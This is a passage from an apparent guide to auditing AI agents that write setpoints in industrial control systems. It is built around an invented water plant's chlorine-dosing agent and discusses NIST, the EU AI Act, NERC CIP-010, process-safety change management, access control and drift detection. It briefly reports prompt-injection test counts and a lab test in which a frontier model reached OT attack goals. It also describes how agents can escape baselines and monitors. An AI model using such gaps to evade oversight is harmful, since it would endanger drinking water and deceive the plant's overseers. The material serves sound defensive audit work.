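They also applied the method to the 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and then tried to pull over with the person still underneath. Public records were enough to assess only 51 of the questions. They rated both Cruise's poor disclosure and the car's decision to pull over as major nonconformities. The method assigned the disclosure failure to governance and the pull-over to AI decision-making, with different remedies, whereas a plain list would have shown two findings of equal severity.

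One analyst derived the questions, and nobody has tested whether two assessors would give the same scores. The added scores also come from the same management records as the original finding. Using the method, the plant's auditor could find that a comparison with laboratory results is missing, but somebody else would have to make it.

### NIST's framework and its unfinished profile

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in 2023 and now under revision, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. At the invented plant, "govern" would mean deciding who answers for the agent, "map" would mean describing what it does and whom a bad dose could harm, "measure" would mean testing it, and "manage" would mean acting on the results. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it is too general to provide a criterion for judging a chlorine dose.

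In April 2026 NIST announced that it would develop a version, or "profile", for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) says that the profile will address operators' need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing, as well as the constraints of old equipment. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system whose users watch for changes in the environment outside "verified regions of validity". This approach would suit the dosing agent well. Its verified region would be dry weather, and the plant would need a way to detect when conditions had moved outside that region.

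No draft of the profile seems to have followed. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September 2026, mentions a framework for evaluating AI systems that was open for comment, but not a draft of the profile. The page may not list everything, so an auditor should check again. NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence" (SI) under an executive order of 29 September, so a search for the draft may need both "AI" and "SI".

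*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is easy to mistake for the profile, but it is a different document. This preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI, rather than running a plant.

### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this class. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU product law. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital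 infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises the draft's test for infrastructure as three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, intends it as a safety component.
- The use concerns the management or operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
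- The organisation using the system is a "critical entity" that the authorities have designated under a separate EU directive.

On this reading, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of injury or damage. It might detect a dangerous situation, limit the harm, or supervise another system that does either. Systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost are not safety components.

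The provider classifies the system, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. The classification depends on the purpose stated across the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes them. If a utility buys a tool that is not high-risk and repurposes it in a way that makes it high-risk, the utility becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

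### Is the dosing agent high-risk?

If the invented plant were in the EU, its agent could be high-risk under Annex III only if it were a safety component and the authorities had designated the plant's owner as a critical entity. Without that designation, the agent would not be high-risk under Annex III, even though the same agent at a bigger utility nearby might be.

None of the Commission's draft examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page concerns chemical dosing. The example that works most like the dosing agent is a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. It is high-risk, while a traffic-analysis system that does not directly trigger changes is not. The closest example in subject, a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, is also high-risk. Both examples suggest that the dosing agent is high-risk too, because it acts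 directly on the process and people could fall ill if it doses too little.

The dosing agent's supplier would probably argue that the agent merely optimises chlorine use. The supplier could add that chlorine protects the people who drink the water rather than the physical integrity of the waterworks, and that the plant has a separate trip. The AI Act Service Desk does leave out a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. But the dosing agent's trip only guards against too much chlorine, so it would not stop the underdosing in the storm example.

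The agent is probably high-risk if its owner is a critical entity, but this is uncertain because the draft examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it flags them for an operator to check. The reasons given for the examples also conflict. A system that spots heavy vehicles on weak bridges counts as an additional safety component partly because the bridges can be managed without it, yet a maintenance predictor is excluded partly because the infrastructure can function without it. Operators could run the invented plant without the agent, so its supplier could cite the maintenance example to argue that the agent is not high-risk, and a regulator could cite the bridge example to argue that it is.

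Moving the agent from autonomous to approval mode might not change the result. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission says that human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification. But several of the excluded grid systems only inform an operator, so a purely advisory version would have a better case for exclusion. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, interprets the guidelines to mean that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component whatever its stated purpose. If that applies to infrastructure as well as to products, it strengthens the case against the supplier.

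The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. An auditor should therefore ask for the supplier's written classification and the reasons for it, and compare them with how the plant actually uses the agent.

### Duties, outside assessors and dates

For a high-risk system, Article 12 requires automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

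These duties would give the plant's auditor firm criteria, because an unlogged decision or an untrained supervisor would be a breach of law and not just a departure from good practice. The criteria mostly cover the conditions for good decisions. Article 15 is closer to the decisions themselves. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but the Act does not define accuracy for a chlorine dose.

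Under Article 43, the provider of an infrastructure system in Annex III can do the conformity assessment itself, a procedure called internal control, so no outside assessor needs to confirm any of this. The product route differs because it covers only products that EU law already requires a third party to assess.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

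Systems in use before a cutoff date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the sources disagree on the date. The European Commission draft gives 2 August 2026, while McCann FitzGerald gives 2 December 2027. For an agent installed in September 2026, that difference could decide whether the duties apply, so the plant's lawyers should read the amended Article 111 itself. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter to a municipal water utility.

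### Who should do the audit

Auditors usually treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of money and reporting lines. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too crude for agents. They would grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales, and take the lowest grade as the result:

- **Control of the auditor.** Grade 0 is self-review. Grade 3 is an auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays.
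- **Shared components.** Grade 0 means that the auditor uses an AI system with the same model and tools as the agent. Grade 3 means that they share no learned component and get their data by separate paths.
- **Evidence.** Grade 0 is the agent's own account. Grade 1 is an ordinary log on the provider's systems, and grade 2 is a signed record with an outside witness, so that later tampering would show. Grade 3 also protects against fabrication at the start.

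The scale for shared components is the least familiar. If the agent and an AI auditor each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

probability that both miss it = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and independent misses, both miss 1 per cent of faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, both miss about 5 per cent. The judges were rating text, not auditing, so the figure for an audit could be quite different.

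The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agent's tools and permissions, maps who pays and controls whom, compares the software on both sides, grades the records, probes the agent's behaviour, has a named person sign the opinion, and reports the three grades with it. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

Applied to the invented plant, with a supplier that does disclose its model, the grades might be:

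| Audit of the dosing agent | Control | Components | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's quality team has the same model review the supplier's logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An outside firm, paid by the plant, does the same | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The plant's internal auditors recalculate doses from laboratory samples, using signed and witnessed records | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| An outside firm, paid by the plant, does that recalculation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

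The recalculation uses ordinary water chemistry. The dose should equal the chlorine the water uses up plus the amount that should remain. The samples matter as much as the formula, because if the auditor took readings from the same chlorine sensor as the agent, a faulty sensor would mislead both.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest provisional minimum grades of 3, 2 and 3 for safety-critical systems, which would require an auditor appointed by a third party. They give the Act's internal control a grade of 1 for control of the auditor. They also acknowledge that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, an independent auditor with perfect records could still check nothing but passwords.

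### How far to trust self-assessment

Much of the current system depends on operators and suppliers assessing themselves. Providers classify their own products under the EU Act, and CISA accepts proof that a vendor conducts regular security audits in place of audits by the owner. The UK government's 2026 toolkit for managing AI risk in the public sector is also a self-assessment. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it calls for testing by people independent of the project team but doesn't specify how independent they should be.

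There are good reasons for this. The supplier knows what data went into the model, the operators know the plant, and few outsiders understand both. A small utility may be unable to pay for an outside specialist, and its own staff can check the agent every week instead of once a year. Outsiders also don't always check their own tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the UK's audit regulator found none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

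In their model, changing the audit method can also matter more than changing the auditor. An internal team with different software and well-protected records finds and reports 51.6 per cent of missed faults in the worst case, compared with 8.9 per cent for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. These results follow from assumptions, such as that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds and an outside firm 90 per cent. They show that the argument is coherent, but nobody has measured either figure in a real audit.

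The objection to self-assessment is mainly about incentives. A supplier that describes its agent as an optimiser may avoid the EU's high-risk duties and win the sale. The managers who bought the agent have reason to hope it works, and the supplier may hold the only logs. Outside certification doesn't remove all of these problems, since the company usually pays the certifier, but it makes unwelcome findings harder to hide.

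It seems reasonable to accept the supplier's word on matters only the supplier can know, such as the training data, as long as the contract lets the plant's auditor inspect the underlying records. The supplier's claims about the agent's performance need evidence that the supplier does not control. A water plant can get this evidence with little extra work, because its staff already test the treated water. Those tests are independent of the supplier but not of the plant, so an outside auditor should also take a few samples, preferably after heavy rain.

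## Who or what made the decision: authority and access

Before judging whether a dose was right, an auditor needs to know who or what set it and whether the plant had allowed that. With a human operator, the auditor can usually learn both from the account name, because the account belongs to one person, whose job includes setting doses and who can be asked about them later. When an AI agent uses the account, the auditor has to establish separately who or what set the dose, whether it was allowed to, and who can be asked about the decision.

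### Permission, authority and responsibility

Permission is what an account can technically do. Suppose the supervisory system at the invented water plant lets the dosing agent's account write any dose from 0 to 5.0 mg/L. Authority is what the organisation has allowed. The agent is allowed to set doses on its own only within its operating envelope of 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Software can have permission and authority, but responsibility must rest with a person or an organisation.

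Operators' accounts, like those of AI agents, often allow actions that their users aren't authorized to take. Plant managers accept this for operators because operators know the procedure and could lose their jobs for ignoring it. An agent stays within its authority only if engineers have built the limits into its software or into the equipment that receives its commands.

An access review, in which managers check that each account holder still needs access, can miss the difference between access and authority. Suppose the invented plant has 14 oper

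accounts and one for the agent. The reviewer confirms that all 14 operators are employed and licensed, and that the agent's account is still in use. In the same month, a software fault makes the agent skip its envelope check and write 3.4 mg/L without asking for approval. The supervisory system accepts the value because it is below 5.0 mg/L. The review was accurate, and the plant may meet the access requirements of IEC 62443, but nobody compared what the account did with what the plant had allowed.

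A script that checks every dose against the envelope would catch this fault. To run it, the auditor needs a written envelope and a reliable way to tell the agent's writes from the operators'.

### How many plants have given AI a write path

The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, asked about write access in a 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37 per cent of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26 per cent can send data or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud. Respondents did not know whether another 26 per cent could do so.

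Help Net Security gives no sample size, so it is hard to say how precise these figures are. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) also lists a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor, as co-presenter of the results. Multiplying 37 per cent by 26 per cent would not give a reliable estimate of how many organisations have a write path, because the first figure includes pilots and the second may not.

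The share who were unsure may be the most dependable figure, since people generally know when they don't know something, while some of those who answered "no" could be wrong. These systems typically involve an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and according to the SANS report, no single party documents whether the combined setup can send commands to control systems. The AI platform produces a number, the cloud host carries messages, and the vendor's equipment accepts setpoints from approved connections. Each company can describe its own part correctly, but only someone who puts the three descriptions together would learn that the AI can change the process.

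Few organisations seem to have formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect the physical process, the safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey in which only 11.9 per cent of respondents had done so. Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored the survey, which was mainly about AI for cybersecurity. Only 7.9 per cent had deployed such AI for several functions, so many of the others may have had little to review.

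### Tracing one dose from the cloud to the pump

Suppose the hypothetical agent's model runs in its supplier's cloud and chooses a dose of 1.9 mg/L. The value passes through four systems before the pump changes speed.

| Step | What happens | Who holds the evidence | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | The model takes in recent readings and produces the dose | The supplier; the cloud host has the connection logs | Whether the plant received this value |
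| Vendor gateway | A computer at the edge of the plant's network receives the dose and logs in to the supervisory system | The gateway's vendor, which may be a different company | Who else can send values through the gateway |
| Supervisory system | The server checks the account, stores the setpoint and passes it on | The plant's OT staff | What else the agent could write to from here |
| Controller | The PLC accepts the setpoint and changes the pump's speed | The plant's instrument engineers | Whether the agent or a person chose the value, if the log names only the supervisory server as sender |

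The supervisory system deserves the most attention because it usually communicates with much more than one pump. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which one supervisory gateway held authenticated sessions to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the AI model had identified. Even if firewall rules at the invented plant showed that the agent connects only to the supervisory server, the auditor would still have to check which controllers the agent can reach through that server.

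An auditor can ask the plant to test the path. While the pump is isolated and an engineer stands by, the supplier sends a value that the agent wouldn't normally produce, such as 1.87 mg/L, and the auditor looks for it in all four sets of records. The clocks must agree to within two and a half minutes, because the agent writes every five minutes and a larger difference could lead the auditor to match an entry with the wrong decision.

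The supplier then attempts writes that should fail, such as setting a dose of 3.4 mg/L without approval or sending a command to a different pump. The auditor records which system blocked each one. If only the agent's own software blocked the 3.4 mg/L dose, the account still has permission to write it, and a fault or an intruder could use that permission.

Collecting the records may take longer than the test. Dragos (2025) reports that 31 per cent of respondents to an earlier SANS survey had no central inventory of remote access points, so some plants may not know how many vendor gateways they have. Evidence inside the plant can also be split between departments. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders had not integrated their IT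 and OT security operations. Palo Alto Networks, which ran that survey, sells security products, but the figure makes it plausible that an auditor would have to visit two departments as well as two or three companies.

### What role-based access can and cannot limit

Role-based access assigns permissions to roles rather than to individuals. For example, operators might be allowed to change setpoints, and contractors only to view them. Many enterprises already use role-based access for AI agents, according to *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026).

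In *Securing AI Agents*, Ganie (2025) tested role-based access control on an industrial AI platform. A person logs in and receives a token, a digital pass that contains their role, their permissions and an expiry time. Software checks each request to an agent against these permissions, refuses anything the role doesn't allow, and logs the attempt. Ganie simulated 200 sessions, of which 50 contained malicious or unauthorised requests, such as a client trying to reconfigure an agent. Without access checks, all 50 got through. Roles alone blocked 44, and roles with a two-step login blocked 49.

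Ganie also made 30 attempts at prompt injection, which means sending a language model text meant to override its instructions. The number that succeeded fell from 22 without access checks to 6 with roles, and to 1 when the two-step login was added. The improvement from the login is puzzling, because a second login step confirms who is typing but doesn't obviously affect what they can type afterwards. The samples are also small.

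The larger limitation for a dosing agent is that these roles belong to the people who use the agents. Ganie's test agents retrieved documents, predicted failures and answered questions, but none wrote to a controller. The invented agent runs every five minutes without anyone requesting a dose, so checking users' roles would not restrict what it writes to the controller.

The plant could instead give the agent its own role, with permission to write only the dose setpoint. This would stop it from switching off a pump, for example. However, a check like Ganie's depends only on the role, the action and the resource, so it allows or refuses a dose of 1.2 mg/L and one of 2.4 mg/L alike. Ganie mentions hybrid systems that also use the time, the location or the state of the system. The invented plant could use one to block the agent's writes while operators clean a filter. Such rules bring permission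 closer to authority, but only where engineers can express the authority in terms of something the system measures. For example, it would be sensible to let the agent act alone only when the chlorine sensor is reliable, but that limit is difficult to program.

Access restrictions are still worth having. Food Engineering cites an IBM study in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access restrictions for AI. The 97 per cent is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for organisations that had no breach, which may lack such restrictions almost as often.

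### Identity standards are at an early stage

An agent with its own role also needs its own identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The February 2026 draft received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

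Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) in May. In its notice of the guidance, CISA (2026) says the risks of agents include accountability gaps and privilege escalation (software gaining more access than intended). According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the guidance concerns IT environments and focuses on agents based on large language models. The dosing agent fits neither description, so its auditor would do better to audit it against the plant's own written policy and draw on the guidance when judging whether that policy is adequate.

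### An agent with an operator's login

Old supervisory software may support only a few accounts, and a supplier setting up a pilot may use an operator's. Suppose the dosing agent logs in as Keller, an invented operator. The log shows Keller changing the dose 288 times a day, including on days off. An access review finds nothing wrong, because Keller is employed and licensed. Keller's licence also appears to cover decisions the agent made.

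An intruder with the same password would be hard to distinguish from either of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that, in a separate SANS survey, compromise of identities and credentials shared between IT and OT was one of the two most frequently cited incident types, at 31 per cent.

The auditor can detect a borrowed login by comparing the log with the shift roster, or by looking at the time between changes, since people rarely enter setpoints at exact five-minute intervals all night. The borrowed login is a nonconformity even if every dose was good, because Keller had authority to set doses but not to delegate it to software. It also makes the agent harder to stop, because disabling the account would lock Keller out as well.

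### An agent that changes the production schedule

Suppose the invented plant adds a planning agent on the business network to move water production to hours when electricity is cheap. Scheduling software automatically converts the agent's plan into flow setpoints. The agent has no account on the control system, so it won't appear in any review of control-system access, but it still has a write path because its output changes setpoints.

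Almost anything can eventually affect a setpoint, including the weather forecast and the price of electricity, so a practical place to draw the line is where a person decides whether to put the change into effect. If a planner reads the proposed schedule and can reject it, the agent advises the planner, and the auditor examines how carefully the planner checks. If software applies the schedule to the pumps unless someone objects, the plant has delegated the decision about flow and should document who allowed it. Engineers can find such paths by working backwards from each important setpoint through everything that can change it, whereas starting from a list of control-system accounts would miss them.

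### Two agents with separately harmless permissions

The dosing and planning agents can also cause problems together. Engineers estimate disinfection by multiplying the concentration of chlorine left in the water by the contact time. In a simplified version for the invented plant, this product must be at least 15. The water uses up 0.7 mg/L of chlorine, and the contact tank holds 300 cubic metres.

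| Situation | Dose | Chlorine remaining | Flow per hour | Contact time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest dose, usual flow | 1.0 mg/L | 0.3 mg/L | 300 m³ | 60 minutes | 18 |
| Usual dose, highest flow | 1.5 mg/L | 0.8 mg/L | 600 m³ | 30 minutes | 24 |
| Lowest dose, highest flow | 1.0 mg/L | 0.3 mg/L | 600 m³ | 30 minutes | 9 |

A reviewer who checked each agent separately would accept the dosing agent's lowest dose at the usual flow and the planning agent's highest flow at the usual dose. If both agents go to those limits at the same time, the water is not properly disinfected, although neither has exceeded its authority.

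Financial auditors check whether any employee holds permissions that one person should not combine, such as creating a supplier and approving its payments. An auditor could use a similar list for agents, but a process engineer would have to write it, because the conflicts arise from the chemistry and can't be seen in the account settings. Ten agents would form 45 pairs, and the engineer could start with those that affect the same water.

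If the production manager is responsible for the schedule and the treatment manager for the dose, neither is clearly responsible for disinfection.

### The evidence to ask for

The main document is a delegation register, a signed list of the decisions the organisation has given to agents. The dosing agent's entry might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and mode | Chlorine dose; autonomous inside the operating envelope, approval outside it |
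| Authority | 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L; steps of at most 0.1 mg/L; listed plant states only |
| Granted by | Plant director, with signature, date and expiry date |
| Who answers for the result | Treatment manager |
| Who can stop the agent | Any operator on shift |
| Identity | An account that no person or other software uses |
| Write path | Date and results of the last test |
| Combined effects | Planning agent, through flow and contact time |
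| Withdrawal | Date and results of the last drill |

The auditor should check that the director was allowed to grant this authority. The invented plant has a rule that a licensed operator makes every change to the dose. Unless the plant has amended that rule, each of the roughly 102,930 changes a year that the agent makes without approval is a nonconformity. If the requirement comes from the law or the plant's permit, the director cannot waive it.

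Even a well-designed register can be out of date, so the auditor compares it with the setpoint history and traces every change to a person or a register entry. Changes that match neither may come from an agent that management doesn't know about. An entry with no matching changes suggests access that the plant could remove. The comparison only works if each agent appears under its own identity in the supervisory system's log, so the auditor should check this in the log itself, not in the supplier's diagram.

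The plant also needs proof that it can withdraw the agent's access. If the system checks only a token that remains valid for an hour, the agent could write another 12 doses after its account is disabled. To test this in a drill, an operator withdraws the access, the auditor records the time of the agent's last write, and the supplier tries to reconnect. The pump's controller will probably hold the agent's last setpoint, so an operator has to take over and adjust the dose by hand long enough to show that the shift can still do so.

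Plants may be too optimistic about their ability to run manually. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that every security chief who answered a SANS question expected operations to continue through a full compromise of the company's IT. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems, and 40 per cent did not know. Withdrawing one agent is much easier to manage than losing the whole supervisory system, because operators keep their screens and alarms. But only 58 per cent of the leaders' tabletop exercises required plant managers, engineers and operators to take part, so a record of an exercise may not show that the people who would set the dose have practised doing so manually.

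## What counts as a change to the system

By signing the dosing agent's entry in the delegation register, the director of the invented water plant approves a particular model to dose a particular kind of water. The approval stays valid until it expires, even if the model or the water changes within a month. Auditors have an established way of checking whether equipment still matches what was approved, but they mostly compare files and settings, so they can miss several things that alter an agent's doses.

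### How auditors check changes now

Engineers first record an approved baseline, which lists the software versions, settings and connections of each machine. Anyone who wants to alter something files a request. A reviewer assesses the risk, an authorised person approves the request, and engineers test the change, install it and update the baseline. Someone periodically compares the running system with the baseline.

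An auditor can check this process in two directions. Suppose engineers at the invented plant replaced the program in the dosing pump's controller in March. The auditor can start from the request and check that the review, approval and test came before the installation. The auditor can also export the running program, compare it with the baseline, and look for a request that explains each difference. The second check matters more because it can find changes that nobody requested, which a sample of requests can't include.

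### Changes under NERC's CIP-010

CIP-010 is the part of NERC's mandatory security standards for the power grid that deals with changes. The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires companies to keep configuration baselines that include operating systems and firmware, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines*.

Its successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, drops the list of baseline items. Companies must instead authorise changes that "alter the behavior" of their technical security safeguards, and verify afterwards that the safeguards still work. For the systems that matter most to the grid, they must also test each change beforehand and record how the test environment differed from the real one. They must check these systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, a period in which the dosing agent would make 10,080 decisions.

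FERC approved the new version partly because virtual systems no longer sit on specific servers, which makes a fixed baseline awkward. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives 1 July 2028 as the effective date, while Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April. July looks right, since the standards take effect in the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after 26 May 2026. Companies can adopt them from late November 2026, so auditors may soon encounter both versions.

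CIP-010-5 could reveal less about changes to an AI agent than CIP-010-4 does. If a supplier replaces an agent's model and the software's version number changes with it, a comparison under CIP-010-4 should show the difference. Under CIP-010-5, the company defines which changes affect its security safeguards, and it could reasonably decide that a model that picks different setpoints affects none of them. NERC lists software updates among the changes that may affect safeguards, so a cautious company would require authorisation for the new model anyway. But the required test would check only whether safeguards such as access restrictions and security logging still worked, and would not cover the setpoints.

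NERC also accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically. This works well for virtual machines that software creates from an approved image, because the copies start out the same. But if a model retrains itself every week, a single approval of the retraining process would cover models that nobody had tested.

### Changes under process safety law

The US rule on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, is about physical accidents (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). It applies to processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities. The threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds, so a single one-ton cylinder would exceed it.

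The rule's "management of change" paragraph requires an employer to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before any change, the written procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it affects, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Affected staff must receive training before the changed process starts up. At least every three years, the employer must audit its own compliance, and someone who knows the process must take part. The Environmental Protection Agency has a nearly identical rule, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024).

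The rule is meant to prevent catastrophic releases, so a reviewer could conclude that a new dosing model can't cause a chlorine leak and stop there, even if the model might leave the drinking water underdosed. Still, the rule offers a broader pattern for auditing agents than CIP-010 does. A non-binding appendix in the eCFR counts raw materials, processing conditions and "computer program revisions" as possible changes. It also lets operators adjust the process within written limits and calls for a review of any operation outside them. By analogy, the agent's 288 daily setpoints do not count as changes, but raising the top of its operating envelope from 3.0 to 3.5 mg/L does.

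The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. An engineer can swap a worn pump for an identical one without a review. A supplier might claim this exemption for a new AI model if the specification requires only that the agent read certain sensors and write a dose between 1.0 and 3.0 mg/L. A model that always set the dose to 1.0 mg/L would meet that specification. The auditor should reject the claim unless the specification defines how accurately the agent must dose, and in which conditions, and the new model has met that requirement in a test.

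Temporary changes need a time limit because, according to the appendix, they tend to become permanent and have caused several catastrophes. Engineers at the invented plant, for example, might widen the envelope during an algal bloom and forget to narrow it again.

Handing the operators' dosing decisions to software is itself a change, because it alters their work, the procedure and the technology at once. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, describes a 2009 memorandum by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, on when personnel changes need a management-of-change review. The auditor should look for a review of the handover, and for another if the plant later moved the agent from approval to autonomous mode. If the file begins with the agent's first software update, the plant may never have reviewed the handover, which was the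 largest change.

### What can alter an agent's decisions

The dosing agent runs on a model of plant data, while the plant's planning agent might be built on a language model. Both kinds of model have weights, the numbers that training sets. An agent built on a language model has more parts that can change, including its prompt (the standing instructions it receives), its tools (the programs it can call) and the documents it looks up.

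| What changes | Example at the invented plant | Would a comparison with the baseline reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored on site | The supplier installs a retrained dosing model | Yes, if the baseline includes the model file |
| Thresholds | An engineer raises the top of the envelope | Yes, if the baseline includes the agent's settings |
| Prompt | A planner tells the planning agent to give more weight to electricity prices | Only if the plant stores prompts as configuration |
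| Tools | The planning agent starts using another price forecast | It should show a new connection, but not new behaviour in an existing tool |
| Retrieved documents | Staff upload a revised pumping guide | Only if the baseline covers the document library |
| Supplier's silent update | The supplier replaces a model in its cloud without telling the plant | No |
| Sensor recalibration | A technician corrects the chlorine sensor | Not in the agent's files; the maintenance log should show it |
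| New raw-water source | The plant switches from a reservoir to a river | No; the operations log should show it |

The plant can extend its baseline to cover whatever it stores itself. The usual tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file. In practice, altering even one character of the file changes the hash. Engineers can record hashes of the model file, the settings, the prompt and each document, and recompute them every night.

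Recalibrating a sensor is easy to overlook as a change to the system because it is good maintenance. Suppose the chlorine sensor read 0.1 mg/L too high while the training data was being collected. Operators knew this from laboratory results and aimed for a reading 0.1 mg/L above the level they needed, and the model learned to do the same. Once a technician corrects the sensor, the agent adds 0.1 mg/L too much chlorine, even though the hashes have not changed.

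When a model runs in the supplier's cloud, the plant has no file to hash and cannot verify a hash that the supplier reports. Monitoring the network would not help much either. Public Utilities Fortnightly contrasts the configuration baselines of CIP-010-4 with the behavioural baselines of another NERC standard, CIP-015-1, which covers monitoring inside the network. Comparing traffic with a behavioural baseline might reveal that the agent is contacting an unfamiliar server, but a message carrying a dose of 1.2 mg/L produces much the same traffic as one carrying 2.4 mg/L.

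The plant could instead keep a set of reference cases, which are fixed combinations of flow, temperature and water quality, and send them to the model every day through a test connection that cannot reach the pump. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same input, a different answer means that something has changed. If a new version differs from the old one on a fraction *f* of all inputs, then *n* randomly chosen cases will reveal it with probability

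1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A set of fifty cases has about a 92 per cent chance of revealing a version that differs on 5 per cent of inputs, but only about a 39 per cent chance if the version differs on 1 per cent. The set should therefore include extra cases from rare conditions such as storms, where a small difference could do the most harm. If a language model answers with some randomness, the plant has to run each case several times and compare the spread of answers between versions.

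CIP-010-5 offers a precedent for this kind of substitute. According to FERC, a company whose system cannot support the 35-day monitoring may document the limitation and use an equally effective alternative. NERC's example of such a system is a "black box" device with few configuration options. FERC was concerned that companies could use the exception without reporting it, leaving regulators without meaningful oversight, so it ordered NERC to write criteria and make reporting mandatory. For each part of an agent that a water plant can't inspect, an auditor could likewise ask to see the plant's explanation of why it can't and what it does instead.

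### Drift, when no file changes

A model can also lose accuracy when none of its files have changed. CISA attributes drift to data that the training set did not represent, and says changes to the production process can also cause it.

Suppose the invented plant's source water slowly picks up organic matter and uses up a little more chlorine, and the agent does not allow for it. Each day the laboratory uses samples to calculate how much chlorine the water needed. The day's error is that amount minus the agent's average dose that day. The error used to average zero, and now it averages 0.10 mg/L.

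The plant has an alarm for any day whose error exceeds 0.20 mg/L. Ignoring random variation, this alarm never sounds, because each day's error is only half the tolerance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the errors from day to day, after subtracting a small allowance:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *k*), with *S*₀ = 0

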